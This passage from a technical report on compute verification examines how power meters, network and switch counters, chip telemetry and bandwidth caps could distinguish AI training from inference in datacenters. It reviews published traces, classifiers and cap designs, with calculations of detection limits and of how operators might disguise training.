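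Even without batch jobs, the daily cycle in power use may be shallow. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a 240-server site using one day of request data from Microsoft, and peak power was only 19 percent above the average. A flat load is therefore weak evidence of training. A daily cycle doesn't rule out training either, because an operator could pause a training run each afternoon and give its machines to users. If the operator trained only when users left machines idle, the total load would be as flat as with batch jobs.

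### What a slow meter retains

The Llama 3.1 405B run shows what averaging does to a training rhythm. A pod of 128 accelerators sends about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds. Suppose the exchange takes one second and the pod sends nothing else. Its traffic then alternates between 812 GB/s and zero, and a meter would record these values:

| Averaging time | Lowest reading | Highest reading |
|---|---|---|
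| 0.5 seconds | 0 | 812 GB/s |
| 15 seconds | 108 GB/s | 162 GB/s |
| 60 seconds | 122 GB/s | 135 GB/s |

A 15-second window contains two or three exchanges, and a 60-second window contains nine or ten. The average is still 131 GB/s, so a slow meter is enough to check how many bytes crossed a pod's edge. But its readings don't show the pauses between exchanges, which could have helped distinguish the training pod from the prefill pod that sends about 120 GB/s of KV cache.

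More generally, a meter that averages over a time τ retains the following share of a smooth cycle with frequency *f*:

|sin(π*f*τ)| ÷ (π*f*τ).

| Rhythm | Length of a cycle | Retained at 0.5 s | At 15 s | At 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode step, Huawei's service | 0.035 s | at most 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Short training step | 1 s | 64% | at most 2% | at most 0.5% |
| Training step, Llama 3.1 405B | 6.2 s | 99% | 13% | 3% |
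| Training step, DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9 s | 100% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Busy and quiet periods in serving | 5 min | 100% | over 99% | 94% |
| Daily cycle | 24 h | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A 15-second meter would therefore retain part of DeepSeek-V3's rhythm, but at the wrong speed. A meter has to take at least two readings per cycle to show the cycle correctly. With one reading every 15 seconds, a 19.9-second cycle would look like one of about 61 seconds, which a verifier could mistake for an ordinary change in demand. A 60-second meter would lose almost all of both training rhythms but keep the bursts and daily cycles in serving nearly intact. It would record mostly the variation that an operator can imitate or flatten by rescheduling work.

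### Detecting training in a facility's power

Electricity use can reveal the same rhythm without access to the network. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, presents production data from large training runs. Accelerators drew close to their maximum power while computing and could fall close to idle power while exchanging gradients. Depending on the job, the time between swings ranged from about one second to tens of seconds. In one recorded run, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (Hz).

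*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm. The verifier would install a meter on the power supply of a whole facility, so it would not have to trust the operator's chips or software. Classifiers that use measurements at the chip can detect faster signals but need closer access.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large facility, so they tested the detector on simulated power data. They took their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, a 2025 study of the electricity grid by Ko and Zhu. Each training step has a high-power phase that lasts for 55 to 80 percent of the step, followed by a phase that uses about 30 percent less power. The model runs at 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second, a range based on reports of grid disturbances near 1 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues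 also made the step length drift slowly, because overheating, faulty parts and crowded links can change it for minutes or hours.

Ko and Zhu did not model inference, which they considered intermittent, small in scale and confined to separate low-power equipment. This does not fit the large serving clusters of 2026, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model, which combines a constant load with three parts. Random variation between 0.1 and 4 Hz represents decode, slow changes in the strength of that variation represent uneven expert load, and short pulses at random times represent prefill. They based this structure on published descriptions of serving systems, but chose the strength of each part themselves and did not check the result against measured serving power. They made the variation stronger than in training so that inference would be hard to distinguish from training.

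In a spectrum, which shows how much a signal varies at each frequency, a regular training step appears as a narrow line. The simulated inference has no such line because its variation covers a broad range. The detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each, between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then looks for a line that persists from frame to frame, even if it moves slowly. Every possible path through the frames gets the score

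(sum of the line's log strength in each frame − number of frequency bins it moved) ÷ number of frames,

where the strength is relative to the median in that frame and a bin is 0.0625 Hz wide. If the best path's score exceeds a threshold, the detector reports training.

The simulated facility devoted 90 percent of its peak power to one main job, and small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector found every main training run whose rate drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 percent of runs with the largest drift, 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a signal at a fixed frequency found 98 percent of runs without drift but only 23 percent at 0.4 Hz. The detector needed at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages it found only 32 percent of runs, so 15- or 60-second readings would be useless for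 this method.

The researchers also tested eight ways to hide the rhythm. Random pauses between steps hid at most 24 percent of the five-minute windows and made training take about 2.6 times as long. Varying the number of micro-batches per step hid 55 percent of the windows in one version and 73 percent in another, without reducing the number of tokens processed per second. But a model learns less from uneven steps. In tests on a model with 30 million weights, the first version needed 267 percent more computing and the second 93 percent more to reach the same result, though these figures could be quite different for a model thousands of times larger. Over a full day, the detector caught every run that used the first version and 87 percent of those that used the second, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run.

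Equipment that smooths power use is a more serious problem. A battery could discharge while the accelerators compute and recharge while they exchange gradients, and the meter would record a flat load. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this, but they suggest placing another meter between the battery and the accelerators. Operators have innocent reasons to smooth the load, because large swings can damage the grid. Choukse and colleagues describe smoothing it with rack batteries, power limits in the chips, and a program that fills the dips with unneeded computation and slows training by less than 5 percent.

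The search range also misses the main rhythm of the two large runs described earlier. Llama 3.1 405B completed 0.16 steps per second and DeepSeek-V3 completed 0.05, both below the detector's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses step times of one to ten seconds, or 0.1 to 1 Hz, which also falls partly below the limit. Kimpson and colleagues argue that an operator who slowed the steps to escape detection would have to use larger batches and might learn less per token, but Meta's and DeepSeek's steps were this slow without any attempt to evade detection. A sharp drop in power also adds weaker lines at multiples of the step rate. Some of these would fall inside the range, but the tests did not include such slow steps. The verifier could extend the range downward by using longer frames, since a 16-second frame is shorter than one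 DeepSeek-V3 step.

### Whether synchronized serving would look like training

Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that decode has a step rhythm but argue that it has no characteristic frequency because the batch changes at every step. This is doubtful for a large, busy replica. A few requests joining or leaving a batch of thousands would hardly change the length of a step, and the time to read the weights stays the same.

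Decode probably wouldn't trigger the detector anyway, because its steps are too fast for both the search range and the 0.1 to 4 Hz that the model assigns to decode. A slow meter that takes two readings per second could still make 35-millisecond steps look like a 0.57 Hz cycle, which is within the search range. But averaging each reading over half a second would remove about 98 percent of the swing, and a 1 percent change in step length would move the apparent frequency by 0.3 Hz. The remaining signal would probably be too weak and unstable for the detector to follow.

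Prefill is a more likely source of false alarms. An accelerator that handled 8,192 tokens in each pass at the public DeepSeek-V3 benchmark's speed of 6,540 prompt tokens per second would complete 0.8 passes per second, which is in the middle of the search range. Prefill has no gradient exchange at the end of a pass, so power might dip much less than it does in training. Overlapping communication with computation would reduce the dips further.

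The number of accelerators working in step also matters. A training run can synchronize most of a facility, while prefill units usually work independently. Suppose 16,000 accelerators form 500 units of 32. If the units start their passes at random times, most of their swings cancel out. The combined swing grows with the square root of the number of units, so it would be about 22 times that of one unit, compared with 500 times if all the units were synchronized. At the facility's meter, the swing would be about 4 percent as large as in the synchronized case.

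Batch jobs could remove this protection if a central program sent work to all units at the same moment. Kimpson and colleagues tested a related case, in which the power of a simulated service rose and fell by 50 percent at 0.9 Hz. All three classification methods in this test labeled the service as training at least 97 percent of the time. The researchers name sustained prefill and large batch jobs as real workloads that might have a similar cycle.

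Their model of serving has some indirect support. Wilkins and colleagues measured two mixture-of-experts models and found that power varied more than the number of requests could explain, and that the variation persisted over time. They attribute this to expert routing, which is consistent with the slow changes that the October model attributes to expert load. But these models ran on single servers. To set a reliable threshold, a verifier would need power readings from a large prefill or batch cluster, taken at least twice a second while the machines were fully occupied.

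## Public cluster traces and the classifiers that need them

To set a threshold from real measurements, a verifier also has to know what the measured machines were doing. Researchers use confirmed labels of this kind, called ground truth, to train a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories such as training and serving, and to count how often it is wrong. Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate labeled recordings. Companies and research institutes have published many recordings of real AI clusters, called traces, but mostly to help others study scheduling and speed.

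### What the public traces contain

Alibaba published the largest of these traces. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of work in a shared cluster called ASI and compares it with older traces, including Acme from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Alibaba also released *cluster-trace-gpu-v2020* (2021), which mixes training and inference. Alibaba Cloud released data on training jobs from August 2023, which it had used to study how jobs compete for the network. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides labelled jobs from a university cluster. A trace from Zhejiang Lab in China includes network traffic, as do the measurements in *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026), a paper on a Japanese cluster. The Azure, BurstGPT and Mooncake traces are logs of requests to language models.

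| Trace | Date and size | Hardware | Uses covered | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Supercloud challenge | 2022; 3,430 labelled jobs | V100 | Training, labelled by type of network | No |
| Acme | 2023; 1.09 million jobs | 4,704 A100s | Training, development, evaluation | Unconfirmed |
| Alibaba, 2020 trace | 2020; 1.26 million jobs | 6,742 T4s, P100s and V100s | Training and inference | Unconfirmed |
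| Alibaba, network study | August 2023; two weeks | Over 800 machines | Training | Unconfirmed |
| Alibaba ASI | 2025; 14 million jobs | 155,410 accelerators from several makers | Training, online and offline inference, development | None listed |
| Zhejiang Lab | Logs from one cluster | 2,000 A100s | Training | Yes |
| SAKURAONE | January to March 2025 | 800 H100s | Training, fine-tuning, evaluation | Yes, but no public data release |
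| Azure | 2024; chat and coding requests | – | Serving | No |
| BurstGPT | Requests with token counts | – | Serving | No |
| Mooncake | An hour of Kimi conversations | – | Serving | No |

A verifier could not get the comparison it needs from the unconfirmed entries, regardless of what they record about the network. Acme does not include serving for users, the 2023 data cover only training, and the 2020 trace contains older neural networks rather than large language models.

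The MIT challenge has the most carefully checked labels, because Tang and colleagues ran the jobs themselves. Contestants get 60 seconds of readings from seven sensors and must identify which of 26 neural networks the job was training. The best of the first attempts used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and was right 93 percent of the time. An accelerator's utilization, memory use, temperature and power therefore reveal a lot about its work. But every job was training, and none of the sensors measured the network.

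ASI comes closest to covering both uses. Its trace marks jobs as training, online inference or offline inference and includes the network's layout, so a researcher can find jobs that occupied several nodes. Li, Yang and colleagues list no field for how much data those nodes exchanged. Users supplied the job types, so some labels may be wrong. Older kinds of models, such as product recommenders, used about 70 percent of the accelerator time for online inference. Alibaba also left out the pretraining of its largest models, which usually runs on separate clusters.

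Zhejiang Lab's trace combines logs of language-model training with traffic data from the network that connected the accelerators, and a network classifier would need both. No public trace in the table combines them for serving.

### From requests to bytes

A typical line in a request log shows when a request arrived and how many tokens were in its prompt and answer. A network record gives the number of bytes that passed a point in the network during a given period. To convert requests into bytes, a researcher has to know the model, its number formats and how the operator divided the work among machines.

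The average Kimi conversation in Mooncake's log has 12,035 prompt tokens and 343 answer tokens. The estimates below use the per-token traffic calculated earlier for each model and assume that no part of the prompt was already stored.

| Model and layout | Traffic between nodes for one request |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, with prefill and decode in one node | 26 KB of text |
| Llama-3-70B, with prefill and decode in separate nodes | 3.9 GB |
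| DeepSeek-V3, spread over nodes as in DeepSeek's own service | 39 to 49 GB |

The same line in the log can therefore mean 26 KB of traffic or almost two million times as much.

KV cache traffic is the easiest part to reconstruct, since the number of tokens determines the size of the cache. Yoon and Yu reconstructed it for requests from Azure, Mooncake and coding agents. They timed 33 prefill runs of Llama-3.1-70B on four H100s and fitted a formula to the times, with a median error of 4.6 percent, which gave them the KV throughput of each request. They calculated that, on a full-speed network, cache transfers would make up about 5 percent of the average wait for an agent's first token, but less than 0.1 percent in ordinary chat.

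Yoon and Yu had to assume how often a session moves to a new decode machine, because the requests alone do not determine it. They tried cases in which 7.6 percent, half or all of the turns needed a full transfer. A network record from the same service would have shown which case was realistic.

A request log also gives a rough idea of timing. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenScale*, replayed Azure's log on real accelerators to test a method for adding machines when demand rises. In a smaller test with made-up requests, they ran two prefill copies and one decode copy of a small Llama model and doubled the request rate for four seconds. The decode copy's network use rose first, followed by its computing and memory use. This order follows from separating prefill and decode. An operator who runs both phases on the same accelerators would have no cache transfers to observe.

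Reconstructing requests from network traffic requires the same knowledge of the model. A transfer of 3.9 GB could be the cache of a 12,000-token prompt in Llama-3-70B or of a 56,000-token prompt in DeepSeek-V3. The estimate is much less reliable if the port also carries expert traffic.

### Switch counters in SAKURAONE

Even a real network record is of limited use if nobody can tell which job produced the traffic. The SAKURAONE cluster has 100 nodes with eight H100s each, and a single medical project had exclusive use of it. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the project continued training two models with about 70 billion weights each, then fine-tuned them. Konishi and colleagues could therefore avoid many of the complications of a shared cloud, but several of the project's jobs still ran at once.

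Each accelerator has its own network port, and a counter on the network card counts the bytes that pass through the port. Konishi and colleagues calculated the data rate from the difference between readings about a minute apart. In a job on 64 nodes, every port on the busiest node carried about 22.6 GB/s, counting both directions. In a job on 32 nodes, six ports on the busiest node carried about 18.9 GB/s and the other two carried about 8 GB/s. If a node runs only one job, all this traffic belongs to that job.

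The switch counters are harder to interpret. A node's ports connect to leaf switches, and spine switches connect the leaf switches to each other. A counter on a link between a leaf and a spine switch adds up the packets of every job that uses the link. During the 32-node job, total traffic on the node-facing side of the leaf switches varied between 255 and 627 GB/s within a few seconds. A job on six other nodes was using the same switches, and the counters gave no way to subtract its share.

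The measurements for the 64-node job are also hard to compare. The busiest node's own counters showed it exchanging about 180 GB/s, but the switches recorded a total of only 45 GB/s to and from all the nodes they served. The job was running in both halves of the cluster, and Konishi and colleagues had switch data for only one half. The minute-long averages from the network cards also do not cover exactly the same moment as the switch readings. Because the two measurements cannot describe the same traffic, comparing them directly would mislead a verifier.

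If a switch counted traffic separately on each port that faces a node, a list of which job used which node would help a verifier match that traffic to jobs. To separate the packets of different jobs on the links between switches, the verifier would also need the source and destination of the packets, or at least of a sample. The verifier would have to trust the operator's list of jobs or find a way to check it.

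Within a single job, byte counts also do not distinguish gradients from other traffic. Konishi and colleagues examined a training benchmark that ran a model with 175 billion weights on 32 nodes. Hand-offs between pipeline stages took 91 percent of one accelerator's communication time, and the all-reduce between data-parallel copies took 4 percent. These are shares of time, not bytes, and the hand-offs may include time spent waiting for the neighboring stage. But they suggest that gradients can be a small part of the communication in a model without experts, as they were in DeepSeek-V3, which has experts.

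### A classifier for chip readings

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) avoids the problem of shared switches by measuring the accelerators themselves. It uses nine readings that NVIDIA accelerators already provide, taken once per second. These are processor activity, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the connection between an accelerator and the rest of its server. Collecting them does not slow the work or expose the model's weights and data.

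Rahman and Tajdari recorded 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others, such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining, though their table lists only 16 in the last group. Fifty-nine of the training workloads were deliberately disguised. The 1,404 runs took about 117 accelerator-hours on nine types of accelerator, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. The training runs used models of up to 70 billion weights, and the inference runs used models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion.

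The software divides each run into 30-second windows and calculates 166 features for each window, including averages, variability, how closely readings repeat after a few seconds, and how quickly memory use grows. A random forest with 400 trees then classifies each window as training or not. Rahman and Tajdari split the runs into five groups, trained the forest on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. They kept all windows from a run in the same group, so the forest could not score well just by matching windows to others from the same run.

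The forest classified 98.2 percent of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the other windows as training. When it learned from eight types of accelerator and classified undisguised work on the ninth, its accuracy was at least 99.4 percent. A forest that had learned from only one consumer chip was often less than 50 percent accurate on data center accelerators.

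A false-alarm rate of about 3 percent would be a problem in a large data center. If 10,000 accelerators were serving users, the classifier would label about 300 of them as training in every 30-second window. A verifier could wait for repeated alarms before acting, which would filter out random mistakes. But if a service resembles training, its accelerators will keep triggering alarms for as long as it runs.

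Prefill is a likely example. In a separate test on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari compared arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read from memory, across 286 non-training setups. It fell within the range for training in 35 percent of them, and some prefill setups matched training almost exactly. Decode stayed outside the range. They conclude that a classifier has to use changes in the readings over time as well as their average levels.

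They also argue that training has a physical signature that an operator cannot remove. For the same number of tokens, the forward and backward passes together need about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone, so training uses about three times as much energy. But a power reading gives energy per second, not per token. An accelerator busy with prefill can process three times as many tokens in the same time as it could in training, and use similar power. To use the argument directly, a verifier would have to know how many tokens the accelerator had processed.

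According to Rahman and Tajdari, the classifier also learned to recognize the NVLink traffic of training that is split across several accelerators. None of its nine readings measures NVLink, so it can only have detected indirect effects, such as changes in power or utilization while the accelerators exchanged data. The result is good evidence that the classifier can recognize training on eight accelerators, but much weaker evidence that it does so because of the network traffic.

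All these results depend on the readings being genuine. An operator who controls the software could substitute readings from permitted work, so the scheme needs hardware that protects the readings, signs them digitally and sends them to the verifier.

### A classifier for the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured power from outside, without relying on the operator's software. They clamped a coil around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded changes in the current ten million times per second. A verifier could own such a probe but would need physical access to every accelerator it monitors.

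The tests covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, training a small set of added weights, and training that collects gradients from several batches before each update. Ten recordings per case gave 170 traces of inference and 510 of training. Another 250 traces came from 25 other tasks, including sorting numbers and leaving the accelerator idle. Each of the 930 traces lasts five seconds.

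The classifier calculates 30 features from each trace, most of which describe how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies. One random forest separates AI work from other work, and another separates training from inference. To test the method on unseen models, Gargiulo and Kulp held back all traces of some models when training the classifier. It then assigned 97 percent of traces to the correct class (training, inference or other work), compared with the 55 percent it would have gotten right by always answering "training".

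The overall accuracy does not show how often the classifier mistakes inference for training. About 32 of the 930 traces were mislabeled, so the error rate for inference could be anywhere from zero, if none of them were inference, to 19 percent, if all of them were. The F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, averaged 0.955 out of 1 with each class weighted equally. That makes the worst case unlikely, but a verifier would want the false-alarm rate for inference by itself.

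The optimizer update was the most recognizable part of training. It spends most of its time moving data in memory, so the current becomes quieter and its spectrum changes. Gargiulo and Kulp arranged the training runs so that every five-second trace contained at least one complete update. With DeepSeek-V3's 19.9-second training steps, only about a quarter of five-second traces would contain a complete update.

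Longer recordings would solve this, and they need not be very large. Most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second. When the researchers kept only one reading in 256, the classifier was still 94.6 percent accurate.

Both classifiers detected most disguised training, but were less reliable when the disguise was new to them.

### No model served across several nodes

Neither dataset contains a model served across several nodes. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight accelerators in one node and did not test a service with many simultaneous users. Gargiulo and Kulp used one accelerator, and their inference runs repeatedly processed batches of 512-token texts, as in prefill, without ever generating an answer. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another study of chip readings, also used a single accelerator.

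Rahman and Tajdari expect that training will remain recognizable on larger clusters because it needs so much communication. That may be true when each served copy of a model fits in a single node. But heavy communication would not help distinguish training from serving for DeepSeek-V3, whose estimated traffic between nodes is heavy in both.

Two of the nine chip readings would also mean something different in a larger cluster. Within a single node, PCIe mainly carries data between an accelerator and the server's processor and memory, but in a job that spans several nodes it can also carry traffic to the network card. In SAKURAONE's 32-node job, the six accelerators with busy network ports averaged 20.3 GB/s over PCIe and the two with quieter ports averaged 8.5 GB/s, close to the rates at the ports. In the 64-node job, however, PCIe averaged 74.5 GB/s while the ports carried 22.6 GB/s, perhaps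 because the PCIe reading captured a single moment and the port figure was an average over a minute.

A classifier trained on single nodes has no examples of serving with this extra traffic. It might misclassify serving a large expert model as training, or it might identify the workload correctly from readings other than PCIe. Only measurements from a multi-node service would show which happens.

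### A dataset with both uses

There is still no dataset that records the same model in training and in serving on the same cluster. Without one, a classifier can learn differences between the models instead of differences between training and inference. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, for example, the largest models appear only in inference, so a classifier could learn to associate certain levels of memory use with inference. Their two-stage classifier reduces this risk by ignoring absolute levels when it separates training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the same models in both training and inference and published all their recordings, but these cover only one accelerator.

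The cluster would need counters at each boundary where a verifier might place a meter:

| Boundary | What to record | Traffic to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a node | NVLink bytes for each accelerator | Tensor parallelism and local expert traffic |
| Edge of a node | Bytes in each direction at every network port | Experts, KV caches and gradients |
| Links between switches | Bytes, plus addresses for a sample of packets | Which job sent what |
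| Edge of a rack | Scale-out and scale-up cables separately | Expert traffic that bypasses the ordinary network |
| Edge of a replica | Totals based on a list of its accelerators | Text in serving, gradients in training |
| Edge of the data center | Bytes in each direction | Users' text and caches from remote prefill |

A cluster like SAKURAONE would be large enough for most of this, although it has no scale-up cables between nodes. At ten bytes per weight, a training copy of DeepSeek-V3 needs at least 84 H100s. Exchanging gradients between copies takes at least two, which would need 168 H100s before counting memory for activations. DeepSeek's serving layout uses 176 accelerators. The same nodes could run training and serving in turn. Each job should first run alone, so that every byte on the switches belongs to it, and then alongside other jobs.

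The serving runs should include at least one layout that keeps each copy of the model within a node, one that spreads the experts over many nodes, and one that separates prefill from decode. Runs at light and heavy load would show whether a classifier recognizes the kind of work or only how busy the machines are.

Ten readings per second would be enough to follow training steps that last several seconds. With 32 counters per node and eight bytes per reading, 100 nodes would produce about 22 GB a day. Following decode would also require short recordings of individual messages.

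The number of separate runs matters more than the length of each recording. Time windows from the same run resemble each other, so thousands of them may contain little more information than a few. To be 95 percent confident that a classifier raises false alarms in fewer than 1 percent of serving runs, a researcher would have to test about 300 independent runs without any false alarms. Researchers should also reserve some models and layouts entirely for testing, since a verifier will encounter some that were not in the training data.

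Researchers may be unable to publish such measurements when they don't own the cluster. The *TRACE artifact*, which accompanies a study of what an auditor can learn from data center measurements, includes labels and results from a monitored run on several nodes, but not the raw readings. The cluster's operator had agreed to the study but not to publishing the data. The study also used a cloud provider's account records, which the researchers withheld because rare combinations of hardware, time and cost could identify customers even without names. They did publish the program that collected the readings, so the owner of another cluster could repeat the measurements.

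An owner who trained an open model on public text would have fewer secrets to protect. To record serving traffic without capturing private conversations, the owner could take arrival times and lengths from the public request logs and fill the prompts with public text. Random tokens could distort the expert traffic, so real text would be better.

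## Two 2026 designs for bandwidth caps, checked against modern serving

A verifier who cannot get such measurements could still use a bandwidth cap, because a cap slows large training runs even if no classifier can recognize them from their traffic. Two groups developed the 2024 proposal further. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a small prototype. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the verification company Lucid Computing, adapts the cap to racks of 72 accelerators. Both designs base their limits on the text, images and other content that a service exchanges with its users, and neither allows for KV caches that travel between pods.

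### The argument for a cap between replicas

Like Scher and Thiergart, Sarbakysh and Moskvin rely on the fact that served copies of a model have no gradients to share. Their argument concerns only the traffic between copies. They accept that a single copy may spread over dozens or even hundreds of accelerators, which exchange a lot of data in both training and serving.

This argument is strong, and the heavy traffic inside DeepSeek's service does not refute it. At the benchmark's speed, the 144 accelerators in a DeepSeek-V3 decode unit exchange terabytes per second, but less than 1 MB/s of text leaves the unit. A cap at the edge of the replica would not limit the expert traffic, because that traffic stays inside the replica.

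Sarbakysh and Moskvin illustrate the difference with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its gradients take up 1.34 TB at two bytes each. If a training copy sends and receives all of them in a ten-second step, it needs

2 × 1.34 TB ÷ 10 s = 268 GB/s.

For serving, they assume 72 accelerators that each handle 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.4 MB/s.

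Training would therefore need about 190,000 times as much bandwidth. The inputs are rough, but even if the gradients were ten times smaller and the serving traffic ten times larger, training would still need about 1,900 times as much.

The estimate depends on what counts as a node. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use "node" to mean a complete copy of the model in this calculation and a single server in their experiment. The 1.4 MB/s is realistic for 72 accelerators that handle every request from prompt to answer. But a single eight-accelerator server in DeepSeek's decode unit sends an estimated 210 to 220 GB/s, more than the 134 GB/s of gradients that a complete copy of the model would send in training in this example.

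### The experiment with four accelerators

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, supervised the experiment as part of a mentoring program. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s. An Ethernet connection between the servers could carry 12.5 GB/s in each direction. A program on each server reported that server's traffic every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly looked at five-minute averages.

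For training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model across all four accelerators. They used fully sharded data parallelism, which sends weights as well as gradients between the servers. For inference, they generated text with Llama 2 70B, images with Stable Diffusion XL and five-second videos with Wan 2.2.

In the main comparison, training sent about 1 GB/s between the servers, roughly 100,000 times the 10 KB/s or so sent by text generation. Other training runs reached 2 to 3 GB/s. Among the inference tasks, image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 MB/s, peaking at about 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds. Video generation produced less traffic because each clip took so long to compute.

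A hard cap of 1 MB/s would need an exception for loading the model. Llama 2 70B is 140 GB at two bytes per weight, so loading it at that speed would take 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them before passing them into the cluster.

The 10 KB/s figure is weak evidence of how much traffic models that span several servers produce. According to the workload description, Llama 2 70B ran on a single server, whose two accelerators had 160 GB of memory between them. Only requests, answers and routine data had to cross the connection. The experiment therefore measured traffic into and out of a replica, which even a sceptic would expect to be low.

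A different setting could have given a very different result. In one test, the service produced answers of about 500 words at one request every two seconds, or roughly 330 tokens per second. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and a hidden dimension of 8,192, so each token's activation takes up 16,384 bytes. If a pipeline had divided the model between the two servers, it would have sent about 5 MB/s, five times the proposed cap. With tensor parallelism over both servers, each would have had to send at least

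2 × 80 × 16,384 bytes × 330 tokens/s = 0.87 GB/s,

which is nearly the 1 GB/s that training produced.

An operator has no good reason to split a model that fits into one server. But each replica of a larger model has to span several servers, so a limit between servers also restricts traffic within the replica, while a limit between replicas does not. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's protocol starts with a limit between servers of 1 to 10 Mb/s (at most 1.25 MB/s) and lets an operator negotiate a higher one if its inference needs more. DeepSeek's decode layout would need at least 170,000 times the top of that range, and a limit that high would no longer slow training. The parties would therefore have to negotiate where the limit applies instead of how high it is.

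Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that production services often use dozens of accelerators on many servers, that they did not consider KV caching, and that inference at leading companies could have a larger traffic footprint. They list finding such cases as one of the next steps.

They also tested DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips rarely exchange data. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still appeared as spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, which their alarm could easily detect.

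A hard cap would be less decisive. The ordinary run's 10 TB would take about 1.4 hours to send at 2 GB/s, while the DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take about 28 hours under a cap of 1 MB/s. If both runs did the same amount of training, the capped DiLoCo run would be about 20 times slower than the uncapped ordinary run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a hundredfold slowdown as an example of a prohibitive one. A larger model would send more data per exchange, so the cap would slow it more unless its steps also took longer.

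The prototype is not secure, because the operator runs the software that reports the traffic and could falsify the reports. Better enforcement seems feasible. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design, an engineering company, has built a prototype that uses programmable network cards to limit the bandwidth of individual servers in a rack.

### Lucid Computing's one-rack pod

Lucid Computing has not yet built its design, but has worked it out for modern hardware. Each pod is one GB200 rack with 72 accelerators and 13.5 TB of accelerator memory. The reference model has 6 trillion weights, which is Lucid's estimate for Anthropic's Fable. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 6 TB and leaves about 7 TB for KV caches and working space.

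Lucid would cap each pod's traffic at 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. This is a thousand times the cap in the 2024 proposal, even though the pod is smaller. Lucid based the cap on an estimate that a rack could read at most 450,000 prompt tokens per second and generate about 100,000. At four bytes per token, the prompts need 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with packaging and encryption. Services that receive many images might need 30 to 60 MB/s. The cap is about twice the worst case, so Lucid expects honest operators not to notice it.

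Lucid can use a looser cap because it is meant to prevent only the training of models much larger than those the pods can serve. The example is a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the size of the reference model. At eight bytes per weight, one training copy needs 480 TB. A pod has 30.5 TB, even counting the memory of its ordinary processors, so a copy has to spread over at least 16 pods. Much of the traffic within the copy is then subject to the cap.

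The second restriction is a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen pod. Pods cannot contact each other directly. If an operator tried to train with a pipeline across pods, each stage would have to send its activations to a pod that holds the next stage, but could not choose which pod receives them. If one pod in 16 holds the next stage, a stage would have to send about 16 messages for each one that reaches the right pod.

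Pods also could not run the tools that AI agents use, such as web search and code execution. A computer outside the pod would run each tool the model calls and send the result back as a new request.

Lucid estimates the slowdown as

(tokens per second without a cap × crossings per token × bytes per crossing) ÷ (share of pods with the right stage × cap).

A pod would normally process 12,000 training tokens per second. With 16 stages, each token crosses between stages 15 times in the forward pass and 15 times in the backward pass. An activation takes up 32,768 bytes, the same as in Llama 3.1 405B, and Lucid assumes that the operator can compress it to a quarter of that:

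(12,000 × 30 × 8,192 bytes) ÷ (1/16 × 125 MB/s) = 377.

Lucid therefore claims a slowdown of at least 350 times and considers 1,000 to 10,000 times more likely, depending on the training method.

These estimates come from an AI-generated analysis, which Lucid credits to "Claude/Fable Deep Research". The analysis gives its formulas, and the peak speed it uses for a rack looks too high. Its figure of 12,000 tokens per second assumes that training uses 40 percent of that peak, and the calculation implies a peak of 720 petaflops. NVIDIA's figure of 720 petaflops applies to a mode that skips half of the multiplications, which large training runs do not normally use. At the 4.5 petaflops per accelerator used in the earlier comparison of racks, the peak is 324 petaflops. The unrestricted run would then process 5,400 tokens per second, and the slowdown would fall from a factor of 377 to about 170.

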